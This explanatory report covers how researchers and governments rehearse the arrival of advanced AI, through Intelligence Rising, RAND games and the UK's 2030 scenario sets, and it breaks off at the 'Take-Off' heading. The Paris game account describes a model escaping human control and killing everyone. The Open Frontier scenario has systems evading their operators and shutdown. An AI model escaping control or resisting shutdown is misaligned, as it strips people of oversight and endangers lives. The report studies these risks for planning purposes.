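# How governments, universities and technology companies have rehearsed the arrival of superintelligent AI

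## What is being prepared for, and how exercises work

Preparation for superintelligent AI means deciding in advance what governments, companies and other institutions would do if AI came to surpass human abilities. Much of this work takes the form of exercises, which can be workshops, written scenarios, or games in which people act out a crisis around a table. Researchers have held them since 2008, and governments and AI companies have joined in since 2023. Some exercises cover war, attack or loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and nobody can readily stop it. Others cover labour displacement (people losing paid work because AI does it instead), the loss of tax revenue from their wages, and the concentration of wealth among the systems' owners. The balance between these subjects matters because an institution that has only practised for an attack may be unprepared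 for mass unemployment.

### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at those tasks. In 1965 I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outperform humans at every intellectual activity, and thought it would be the last invention humans would need to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea of superintelligence from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect well above humanity's in every domain that matters in practice, including social skill and general wisdom.

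Superintelligence requires breadth, so beating every living person at one thing is not enough. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale of AI ability whose top level means outperforming 100% of humans. The scale placed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish at that level in their narrow fields, but listed it as "not yet achieved" for general ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly defines AGI as having roughly the intelligence of the median human, and superintelligence as exceeding humans across virtually everything people do or care about.

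The threshold for AGI is less settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions. One, common in surveys of experts, is that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Another, drawn from psychology, divides intelligence into ten domains and involves testing a system on each. Others depend on how independently a system acts, or on how much it changes the economy as a whole. A system could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ enormously in schooling, culture and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks. Governments can plan without resolving that theoretical objection, but two exercises on "AGI" may concern quite different machines, so the results of each need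 to be reported with the threshold it used. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, for example, Mitre and Predd, writing about work at the American policy research organisation RAND, use the term for both human-level and superhuman-level cognition, so a finding about "AGI" there could be about either.

In recent American government documents, "Super Intelligence" can mean any artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, which appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence, so it covers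 even a chatbot that helps people book a campsite in a national park. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called the change an attempt to rebrand AI with a term that specialists already used for something else. According to the Hindustan Times, the aim was to improve the public's view of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties. The order started a 60-day process for drafting a new legal definition, due in late November 2026, but only Congress could enact one. IBTimes UK reported in *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* that the Food and Drug Administration and the Commerce Department were using the new name by the end of November. Trump also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates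 the stock market, would soon make the term mandatory, but The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reported that neither the White House nor the commission was ready to give details. "Super Intelligence", as two capitalised words, therefore means AI of any strength, while "superintelligence" keeps its older and much stronger sense. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced in October 2026, uses the weaker sense. STL.News (2026) explained at the time that the new label marks no new technical category.

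Officials treat superintelligent AI as near partly because people close to the technology keep telling them that it might be. *AI National Security Scenarios* records the main finding of one workshop, that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to one million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Neither is a prediction. "Possible within five years" is compatible with odds of one in ten or nine in ten, and even a sceptic who expects AGI in several decades, or never, can accept it. Researchers at RAND left open whether AGI would arrive in a few years, a few decades or never, and based their case for preparing on how large the consequences would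 be. That seems a sound reason to prepare, but how much money and attention the preparation deserves also depends a good deal on the odds.

### From a forecast to a wargame

People can think about an uncertain future in several ways, each suited to a different purpose. In a hypothetical small country, 40,000 people work in call centres, and a foreign AI company is selling a system that can do their work.

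A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. A forecaster might say that there is a 30% chance that half of those jobs will be gone by the end of 2029. It is hard to show that a single forecast like this was wrong, because events with a 30% chance often happen. A long record is easier to check, since about three in ten of the events to which she gave a 30% chance should have happened.

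Scenario writers identify critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly and that nobody can now predict, and build contrasting accounts of the future from them. For the call centres, these could be how fast the employers switch to the AI system and whether other firms are hiring. Combining the two gives four futures. The labour ministry tests its only plan, an eighteen-month retraining course, against each. The course works only where the switch is slow and other firms are hiring, and fails in the other three futures. The ministry learns that its plan depends on two conditions it cannot predict. It cannot conclude that the plan has a 75% chance of failing, because a scenario set does not assign probabilities to its futures.

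A tabletop exercise has people act out one of those futures. Players take the roles of the labour minister, the finance minister and the head of the benefits office, and a facilitator tells them that the three largest employers dismissed 20,000 people this morning. The labour minister wants emergency payments, but the head of the benefits office says her staff can process only 2,000 claims a week, so the last families would wait ten weeks. The players consider paying first and checking the claims later. Each minister assumes the other has the power to order this, and nobody knows who does. The facilitator then reads out an "inject", a development written beforehand, in which the AI company has doubled its prices.

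In a wargame, teams respond to each other's moves, which can expose problems with a policy that looked sensible at first. One team plays the government and another plays the AI company. For example, the government team announces a tax on every call that the company's AI system answers. The company team responds by threatening to cut off the country's hospitals, which have come to rely on the system, and an umpire rules that the hospitals could manage without it for four days.

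*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses "wargame" for any reality-based decision-making game, including tabletop exercises and games about disasters or technical failures as well as battles. This report keeps the word for games with opposing teams, but adopts the paper's distinction between quantitative and qualitative games. In a quantitative game, the rules list the permitted moves and determine what each one leads to. In a qualitative game, players can propose any action that is possible in real life, and a moderator works out the result where the story needs one. Two divisions of RAND built rival versions of a "Cold War Game" along these lines in the 1950s. Most tabletop exercises are qualitative.

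Each run of a tabletop exercise or wargame is called a game, and organisers may use the same scenario in many games. Afterwards they usually write an after-action report on what the players discussed and recommended. An institution that acts on the report may produce a playbook, a response plan written before the crisis that sets out who does what under which authority.

### What a game is evidence for

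The ministers in the call-centre exercise found that each thought the other held a particular power, and that nobody had asked whether they could pay before checking until the facilitator forced the question. Exercises are good at revealing gaps like these, and disagreements that stay hidden while everyone talks in generalities. A game with opposing teams can also show how a plan looks from the other side. In his interview with RAND, Mitre gave the example of a US crash programme to build AGI first. This makes perfect sense if keeping the lead is the only aim, but it might spur China into a race that makes the world less stable, a risk that an American team playing alone could miss.

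Games don't show how likely an outcome is, and they are a poor guide to what real leaders would do. Someone playing a finance minister doesn't risk losing an election, and is quite often a retired official or an academic guessing at what a minister would say.

Hogan and Brennen divide the work into preparing, playing, adjudicating and interpreting the game, and deeper problems enter at each stage. The first come from the designer, who decided that the dismissals would happen in a single morning and that the room would include a finance minister but no trade union leader. If the players then recommend faster emergency payments and never mention bargaining with the employers, the designer's choices have partly determined that recommendation.

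The organisers also invite the players. In a small experiment, Hogan and Brennen tested how players' personalities affect the outcome, using language models in place of people. Two models played the leaders of invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both claimed the same province. Each leader stated a plan for the coming year without seeing the other's, and another model, acting as moderator, wrote up what happened. The researchers gave each leader either a "dove" personality, determined to avoid war, or a "hawk" personality, willing to start one, and ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of the 20 runs with two doves, 4 with a dove leading Azuristan and a hawk leading Crimsonia, and 14 with two hawks.

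This is weak evidence about human beings. The hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war, so they could be expected to fight more often, and Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw probabilities. Still, the scenario was the same in every run, and changing the players changed the outcome. The other six runs with two hawks stayed peaceful, so an organiser who ran that version only once, as organisers of human games often must, would have had a fair chance of drawing the opposite conclusion.

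The facilitator also affects the result. In the same software, adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the moderator's instructions introduced upheavals that no player had ordered. Hogan and Brennen wanted this because real crises include such events. A human facilitator makes similar choices throughout an exercise, deciding which inject to read, whose suggestion to follow up and when to move on, and the after-action report may not mention any of them. If a team argued for an hour before giving a joint answer, the report will also make it look as though the team had one view, unless the organisers took notes on the argument.

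Exercises also usually have no control group. Testing whether a hotline between two governments prevents escalation would require many games with the hotline and many without, with similar players in both. Ministers and generals are not available in the numbers this would take, but a computer can run the games quickly. Hogan and Brennen report that an exercise on AI incidents, which takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more, runs in under a minute with a model as the player.

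People who run games answer these criticisms by saying that games are for finding questions, and that testing hypotheses is a job for other methods. I can't think of a better defence, and it mostly succeeds for open-ended tabletop exercises.

 

The reply does not cover every game, because some organisers describe theirs as analytical or experimental, and those claims need repetition and comparison that a single afternoon cannot provide. It also suggests how to read an after-action report. If the players found that no official had the power to make emergency payments, readers can check that against the law, but they have nothing outside the game against which to check a result such as most of the players choosing to shut down a data centre.

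### Military, economic or mixed

An exercise's title is a bad guide to its subject. A game with "the economy" in its title may be about sanctions, and players in a national security game may spend the last hour on unemployment pay. Exercises are better sorted by the event that starts the crisis, the offices most of the players hold, and the subject of the recommendations.

An exercise counts as military if the crisis starts with war, attack, sabotage or loss of control, the players mostly hold defence, intelligence or other security posts, and the recommendations concern stopping or surviving the danger. It counts as economic if the crisis starts with lost jobs, falling tax revenue or concentrated wealth, the players mostly run treasuries, labour ministries, central banks or businesses, and the recommendations concern work, incomes, taxes or ownership. If these three features don't all fit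 the same category, the exercise is mixed. A written scenario set has no players, so its classification depends only on the starting event and the recommendations. "Military" is a loose label for some cases, since an AI system that escapes its owner's control need not involve an army, but security officials usually handle those cases too.

The offices that players hold in an exercise matter more than they might seem to, because players will tend to use the powers of those offices whatever the scenario. RAND's Day After AGI exercises, for example, simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. Players respond to a crisis that has already happened, then ask what should have been ready beforehand.

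It can be hard to say whether an exercise is about jobs or about an attack. Suppose 20,000 people in the country with the call centres have lost their jobs and are furious. A hostile foreign government floods their online groups with forged documents that show ministers taking bribes from the AI company, and crowds attack the company's offices.

The crisis starts with the foreign campaign, and the dismissals are background. If the players are the defence minister, the police chief and the head of intelligence, and they recommend tracing the forgeries and guarding the buildings, the exercise is military, even if the script often mentions unemployment. None of the players has had to decide how 20,000 households will pay their rent. If the finance and labour ministers held most of the seats, or the players recommended wage insurance alongside the police work, the exercise would be mixed. To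 make it economic, the organisers would have to remove the foreign government and start the crisis with the dismissals.

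## 2008–2025: researchers' meetings and the first games of an AI race

Years before the first games about superintelligent AI, computer scientists met to discuss machines that might surpass human intelligence. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a year-long study of the field's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz and Selman explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the aim was for thoughtful computer scientists to reflect on how advances in machine intelligence would affect society.

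In its published terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel when and in what form AI might succeed, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. The panel also had to separate myths from realistic worries in public anxiety about AI. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, it would consider whether researchers needed guidelines, or policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

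AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. Selman says in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, that the meeting was modeled on a 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. Horvitz recalled in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the panel split into three groups, which covered near-term opportunities and concerns, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical problems. The near-term group may have discussed lost jobs, but no group was devoted to work, wages or taxes.

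The panellists mostly doubted that an "intelligence explosion" was coming, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an ever faster pace. They also doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, and suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable. Selman remembered a general feeling that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside the field and were too alarmist. About five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Expert opinion that can change this much in five years is an unreliable guide to how much to prepare. Horvitz traces the One Hundred Year Study, a long-running programme on AI's effects, back to the panel.

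### From free role play to a game with rules

In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried a role play on AI strategy. Participants had to make decisions as a president or chief executive would, which nobody on the AAAI panel had to do. The role play grew into a game, Intelligence Rising, whose development began in 2018, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). CSER's *Intelligence Rising* says the project got its name after Avin received a seed grant.

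The early games had almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, which included generals, diplomats, health officials and campaigners, and could attempt anything they liked. They negotiated, took private actions and then public ones, and the facilitator told them how the world had changed. Each turn covered one or two years, and most games lasted four to eight turns. To keep players realistic but not timid, the designers suggested that about one action in ten be something the player thought the real person had only a 10% chance of doing.

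Unemployment, inequality and unrest, and the redistribution of wealth from AI each came up at least once in these games, and some players tried taxing technology companies or breaking them up. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and other social services kept most people content. Several sources had also told the New York Times that someone had built AGI, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The facilitator decided the result of each action, so the game is not evidence that a basic income would keep people content.

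Because every free-form game was different, the designers struggled to find patterns. In late summer 2019 they spent five days at the Future of Humanity Institute writing rules. The first structured version had eight roles. The United States and China each had a president and a defence chief, and two technology companies each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. There was no finance minister, labour minister or central banker.

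### What happens in a turn

The four teams are the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology company Tencent. The game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, set out four to six rounds of about half an hour each. In each round, a team chooses two actions, at least one of them public, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. Actions can range from a new law to a military strike, and draw on four resources: hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. Because of the two-action limit, a government that uses one action on a trade dispute and the other on a treaty can't also regulate a company in that round.

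Each team also has a supply of AI researchers, or "talent", and must assign all of them every turn, either to basic research or to building products and capabilities. In the online version, developed in 2020, research advances along two lanes. One covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Progress at one level opens the next.

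Teams earn points for breakthroughs. On the slides, a team that invents a general language model gains one unit of talent. The invention also lets the team develop a text-completion product, worth one unit of budget, and automated propaganda, worth one unit of soft power.

The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to decide whether something works, and a five or a six is a success. Under the 2019 rules, each unit of talent on a project added one die. If a project needs only one success, one unit gives it a 33% chance and three units give it a 70% chance, because the chance that all three dice fail is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%. A team that gains talent from one breakthrough is therefore more likely to make the next.

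A team wins if it gets any of its four resources three points above the next highest team's and keeps it there for a full turn, or if it safely develops a "transformative" technology. This can be AGI, which here means a single system that pursues goals, or Comprehensive AI Services, a broad collection of specialised systems that would have a similar effect on the world. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

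Much still depends on the facilitator, who decides what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced system turns out to be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators handled these questions differently.

The rules leave less room for jobs and taxes than the free-form games did. A government team can still use an action to tax Alphabet. Harm from AI products appears as "concerns", which players can try to reduce, or as lower global stability. Unemployment could be represented in either way, but no player has to fund unemployment benefits. Avin and colleagues accepted that they had designed the game around powerful people and neglected the perspectives of people on the margins of society.

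### A game in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* follows a game that 12 academics, AI researchers and former government officials played in Paris. The article describes AGI as a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person.

The game had reached 2026 when the American team blocked all computer chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, told the players that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are. The American and Chinese teams each believed that reaching AGI first would bring them enormous power and wealth, and feared what the other would do with it.

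A series of research breakthroughs then put human-level systems within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned them that a catastrophe would now happen eventually, even if they avoided a war, but that the world might have a chance if they worked together. They kept racing anyway. Sometime in 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself repeatedly, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

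The players chose to impose the chip ban and neglect safety, but the moderator linked the ban to Taiwan. Under the game's rules, the moderator also narrates what an unsafe system does. A different moderator might have given the same choices a milder ending.

TIME points out that the game's creators believe very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and that they built this view into the rules. Gruetzemacher told the magazine he hoped players would leave with a stronger gut sense of how fast things could go wrong.

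### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

The Paris game was one of many. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, that Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They asked what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' views.

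They relied mostly on memory. After 17 of the 43 games, the facilitator filled in an optional form on what had happened. Each of the three then listed answers to the questions separately, using those forms as reminders. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led a session in which they grouped the answers on virtual sticky notes.

Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups:

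| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Neither governments nor trade unions have their own category. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. This probably made the moves better informed, but it also meant that many of the players already took the danger seriously.

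In most games the companies moved faster than the governments could respond. A company would release something that caused a problem, and while the government was dealing with it, the next problem was already on its way. Even when governments planned ahead, they often didn't plan far enough ahead.

Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole one another's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or research secrets, often without the victim noticing. Teams that had led for the whole game discovered near the end that a rival had the same technology. The facilitators think this kind of theft is one of the most likely triggers for a conventional or nuclear war late in a race.

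The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between states. Some groups paused AI development just before the transformative technologies to check whether the systems were safe. This often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators say such caution may be less realistic. In almost every game, someone championed AI safety. Their commitment wasn't always sincere, since a reputation for responsibility can earn a team soft power, and it didn't guarantee a good ending.

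The finding most relevant to wealth is that players often objected when a game moved towards a single company becoming rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues allow that the players may have understood markets well, but suspect they failed to imagine such an outcome, and mention the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. If that suspicion is right, even people with an interest in AI tend to dismiss extreme concentration of wealth, so an exercise on that subject would need it in the script from the start.

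The paper's recommendations are mainly about reducing danger. It advises companies and states to coordinate on safety through binding agreements and technical ways to check compliance, and governments to be ready to nationalise AI companies if regulation fails. Nationalisation would change who owns AI, but the paper proposes it to manage risk and has no plan for sharing the income.

The three facilitators openly acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They designed the game, ran it, supplied the evidence and wrote the paper, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also swapped experiences throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be. Players tended to be young, educated and well-off people in Europe and North America. The facilitators think the technology in the game, which they designed in 2020, matched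 real progress up to 2024 surprisingly well, although they missed the importance of start-ups. Predicting technology well doesn't show that the players behaved realistically, and the warnings about racing depend on the players' behaviour.

### Does a race in the game mean a race in the world?

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project's six years of simulations supported growing fears that runaway competition would lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. This inference is easy to draw because so many groups of players have raced.

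Some research also supports role play. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices predicted very poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. When people took on the roles and dealt with each other, their decisions were much closer to what really happened. However, those researchers could compare the role play with real decisions, which nobody can yet do for the end of a race to AGI.

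The rules of Intelligence Rising also push players towards racing. A team wins by getting ahead of the others or by building the transformative technology. The slides list no way for all four teams to win together, and researchers can't sit idle. Avin and colleagues say they sped up the timeline partly for drama and partly because they couldn't run a realistic role play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated or planned early. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games, which is at least partly a result of that design.

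The rules can't be the whole explanation, though. Before the team added formal victory conditions, Avin and colleagues had seen players in almost all games of the first tabletop version pursue ever more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. The board itself might have encouraged this, because people who see a chart of locked technologies tend to want to unlock them.

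The outcome of an AI race game depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6 points, and if both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 4 points instead of the 6 it would have got if both had held back.

Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster in which each loses 20 points, an average loss of 6. Racing alone is now worth 4 points on average, less than the 6 from holding back together, so neither state gains by breaking an agreement. But holding back alone doesn't remove the danger, so a state that expects its rival to race will still race, and the outcome depends on whether the two states trust each other.

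*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a series of formal models of this kind. The final model adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, or misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers didn't intend). The rivals may then have reason to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

Intelligence Rising is closer to the version with the disaster in it, since an unsafe system makes everyone lose. This fits the mixed record, in which some groups paused and others, like the one in Paris, raced to the end. The outcome of a real race would therefore depend mainly on what leaders believed about the payoffs and about each other. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises recommended a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would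 give an advantage to whoever had it first. Players in Intelligence Rising don't have to decide whether being first is an advantage, because the rules award victory to the team that gets there first and safely.

A game that ends in a race is weak evidence that a race is likely, but better evidence that people who accept the game's assumptions and distrust each other find it hard to stop, even when a moderator tells them where they are heading. Evidence about whether leaders in Washington and Beijing accept those assumptions has to come from what they say and do.

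The designers could test part of this themselves. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", based on research into how to govern advanced AI, and they excluded the games that used it from the 43. If similar groups race less often when the board shows policies as clearly as technologies, the original board probably caused some of the racing.

### The first games for national leaders

American officials had tried something similar by then. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, started a scenario-planning process for the possible arrival of AGI, as he later told TIME. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, at times taking opposing sides to see how a race might unfold under different conditions. The details are classified, and Sullivan wouldn't say how the exercises ended. He said the Departments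 of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce sent people, as did the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence. He didn't mention the Treasury or the Department of Labor.

RAND's game Tsunami explores how national leaders make decisions about a wider set of economic, military and cultural problems as they develop AGI and bring it into their societies. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) defines AGI as AI with abilities equivalent to humans' in most, if not all, domains. Players can win Intelligence Rising by safely developing a transformative technology, so they may never have to govern a country that uses one. Tsunami continues into deployment, when most job losses and falls in tax revenue would come.

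Even so, Tsunami, which comes from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, is mainly about relations between states. A player whose country is losing jobs has a reason to think about unemployment, but mostly as one of the things that affect how that country treats its rivals.

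## 2023–2026: the British government's scenarios for 2030

British officials wrote scenarios rather than having people act out an AI race, as researchers in Oxford and Cambridge did. In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, set out to give departments several contrasting futures to test their policies against. It worked quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five ways the world could look in 2030. The report is dated January 2024, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. A new set of scenarios replaced it in June 2026.

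### From 32 combinations to five futures

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in workshops or reviewed drafts. GO-Science started with 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five critical ones. For each, it wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with human oversight | An early AGI that improves itself and can set its own goals |
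| Ownership and access | Large technology companies control most systems | Start-ups and freely available models are common |
| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI | Safety measures lag behind |
| Use | AI is part of many daily activities | AI is part of fewer daily activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge |

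AGI here means human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence was not on the scale.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. GO-Science limited each uncertainty to two outcomes to keep the number of futures manageable. It acknowledged that this was unrealistically simple and put the detail back later. To shorten the list, the team checked each outcome against every outcome of the other uncertainties and removed implausible or incoherent combinations.

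For example, one good candidate for removal would be a future in which AI reaches human level, anyone can download it, it is reliably safe, few people use it and countries don't cooperate. This conflicts with four of the experts' expectations. They expected highly capable AI to come from large companies that control access to it. They thought open systems would be less safe, because authorities find them harder to regulate, and that safety was more likely if countries agreed on it. They also expected people to use AI more if it was safe.

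Open access with reliable safety is probably the least likely pairing. Ruling it out would remove 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three of the five uncertainties could each still go two ways (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). None of the final five futures has both open access and good safety. The experts' other expectations were less strict, since one of the five futures combines very capable AI with open access.

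This process left 13 combinations. The experts voted on them, and GO-Science wrote full stories for the five that seemed most varied and interesting, which were not necessarily the most likely.

One of the five scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, was mainly about jobs. Its systems score 5 out of 5 for safety, but businesses use them to automate work and keep the rewards, and the public turns against AI. Two others were about dangerous or badly controlled open systems, one was about a system too general for anyone to test fully, and one was about disappointing progress. GO-Science defined superintelligence as exceeding all humans at all tasks, and included it only as a "wildcard", an outcome it thought possible but unlikely by 2030. Departments could use the wildcard as a shock to test their plans.

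GO-Science also commissioned a small study of public reactions to the five futures. Participants put safety ahead of capability, and held government and regulators responsible for safety and for protecting jobs.

### Why jobs became a separate uncertainty

GO-Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute. The Institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and has also run workshops for officials abroad.

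The main change to the method was that the new set made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from the level of use. The first set had included lost jobs under the level of use, as if more AI at work always meant fewer workers, and reviewers objected. Two law firms, for example, might use AI to about the same extent, but one might draft twice as many contracts with the same staff while the other dismisses half its staff and drafts as many contracts as before.

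GO-Science scored each new future from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

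The scale covers only what GO-Science considers plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means much stronger AI than in 2026, and a security score of 5 still allows for some misuse. Scoring adoption and labour displacement separately shows a difference between Augmented Growth and Take-Off. Both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for displacement and Take-Off scores 5.

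### Four futures short of superintelligence

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as computing power, good data and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all computer code, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work, negotiation and judgement. Firms give AI little freedom, partly because many people oppose it, and economic growth barely rises. Job losses mostly affect junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy, and people who have to change career often take a large pay cut. A market fall in 2028 destroys many start-ups, but the largest technology companies do well despite it. Hostile states send AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to argue with voters online before elections, but cyber defence generally keeps up with attack.

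AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download are almost as good as the best private ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, and American, European and Chinese suppliers share the market. GO-Science calls the boost to growth "modest" in one place and "considerable" in another. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most of them find other work, often for much less money. Criminals and hostile states use the same models to automate cyberattacks that last for weeks. Occasionally a system escapes its operators, gathers resources and avoids shutdown. In GO-Science's account, then, loss of control doesn't require superintelligence, or even AGI.

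In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, which meets GO-Science's definition of AGI. It can automate most work that a person could do remotely. The two scenarios differ in how employers use it.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, employers keep people in charge of most tasks because of law, custom and a shortage of computing power. Workers direct teams of AI agents, most firms produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. Real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s, and workers spend the extra money on restaurants, building work and the like, which supports jobs in those industries. Employees therefore receive a good share of the gains, although American companies make the leading systems. The economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. Security is high because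 earlier accidents pushed developers to make AI safer and allied governments to agree on standards.

In Transformation Economy, most firms use the same technology to replace people. From 2029 they automate many jobs that staff can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find another. Unemployment rises to recession levels. The systems mostly do what their operators intend, but two American companies dominate the market, and most of the profits leave the UK.

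In a hypothetical case, a British firm replaces a bookkeeper earning £35,000 a year with an AI service that costs £5,000, saving £30,000. But the £5,000 goes to an American company, the bookkeeper stops eating out and puts off buying a car, and the government loses the tax on her wages and starts paying her benefits. Once enough firms do this, the fall in spending cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought.

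AI as capable as this may arrive well before 2030. GO-Science cites a finding by METR, which measures what AI can do, that by February 2026 leading systems could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours roughly half the time. It also cites a doubling time of about seven months for task length. In these two futures AI completes work that takes an experienced person a month, or about 160 working hours. That is slightly less than four doublings from 12 hours, so at that rate AI would reach it in the spring of 2028. GO-Science warns that METR's figures come from software tasks at partial reliability and may not carry over to messier work. Businesses would also have to adopt AI quickly. Only about a quarter of British firms used it at all in early 2026, while most do in Transformation Economy.

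### Take-Off

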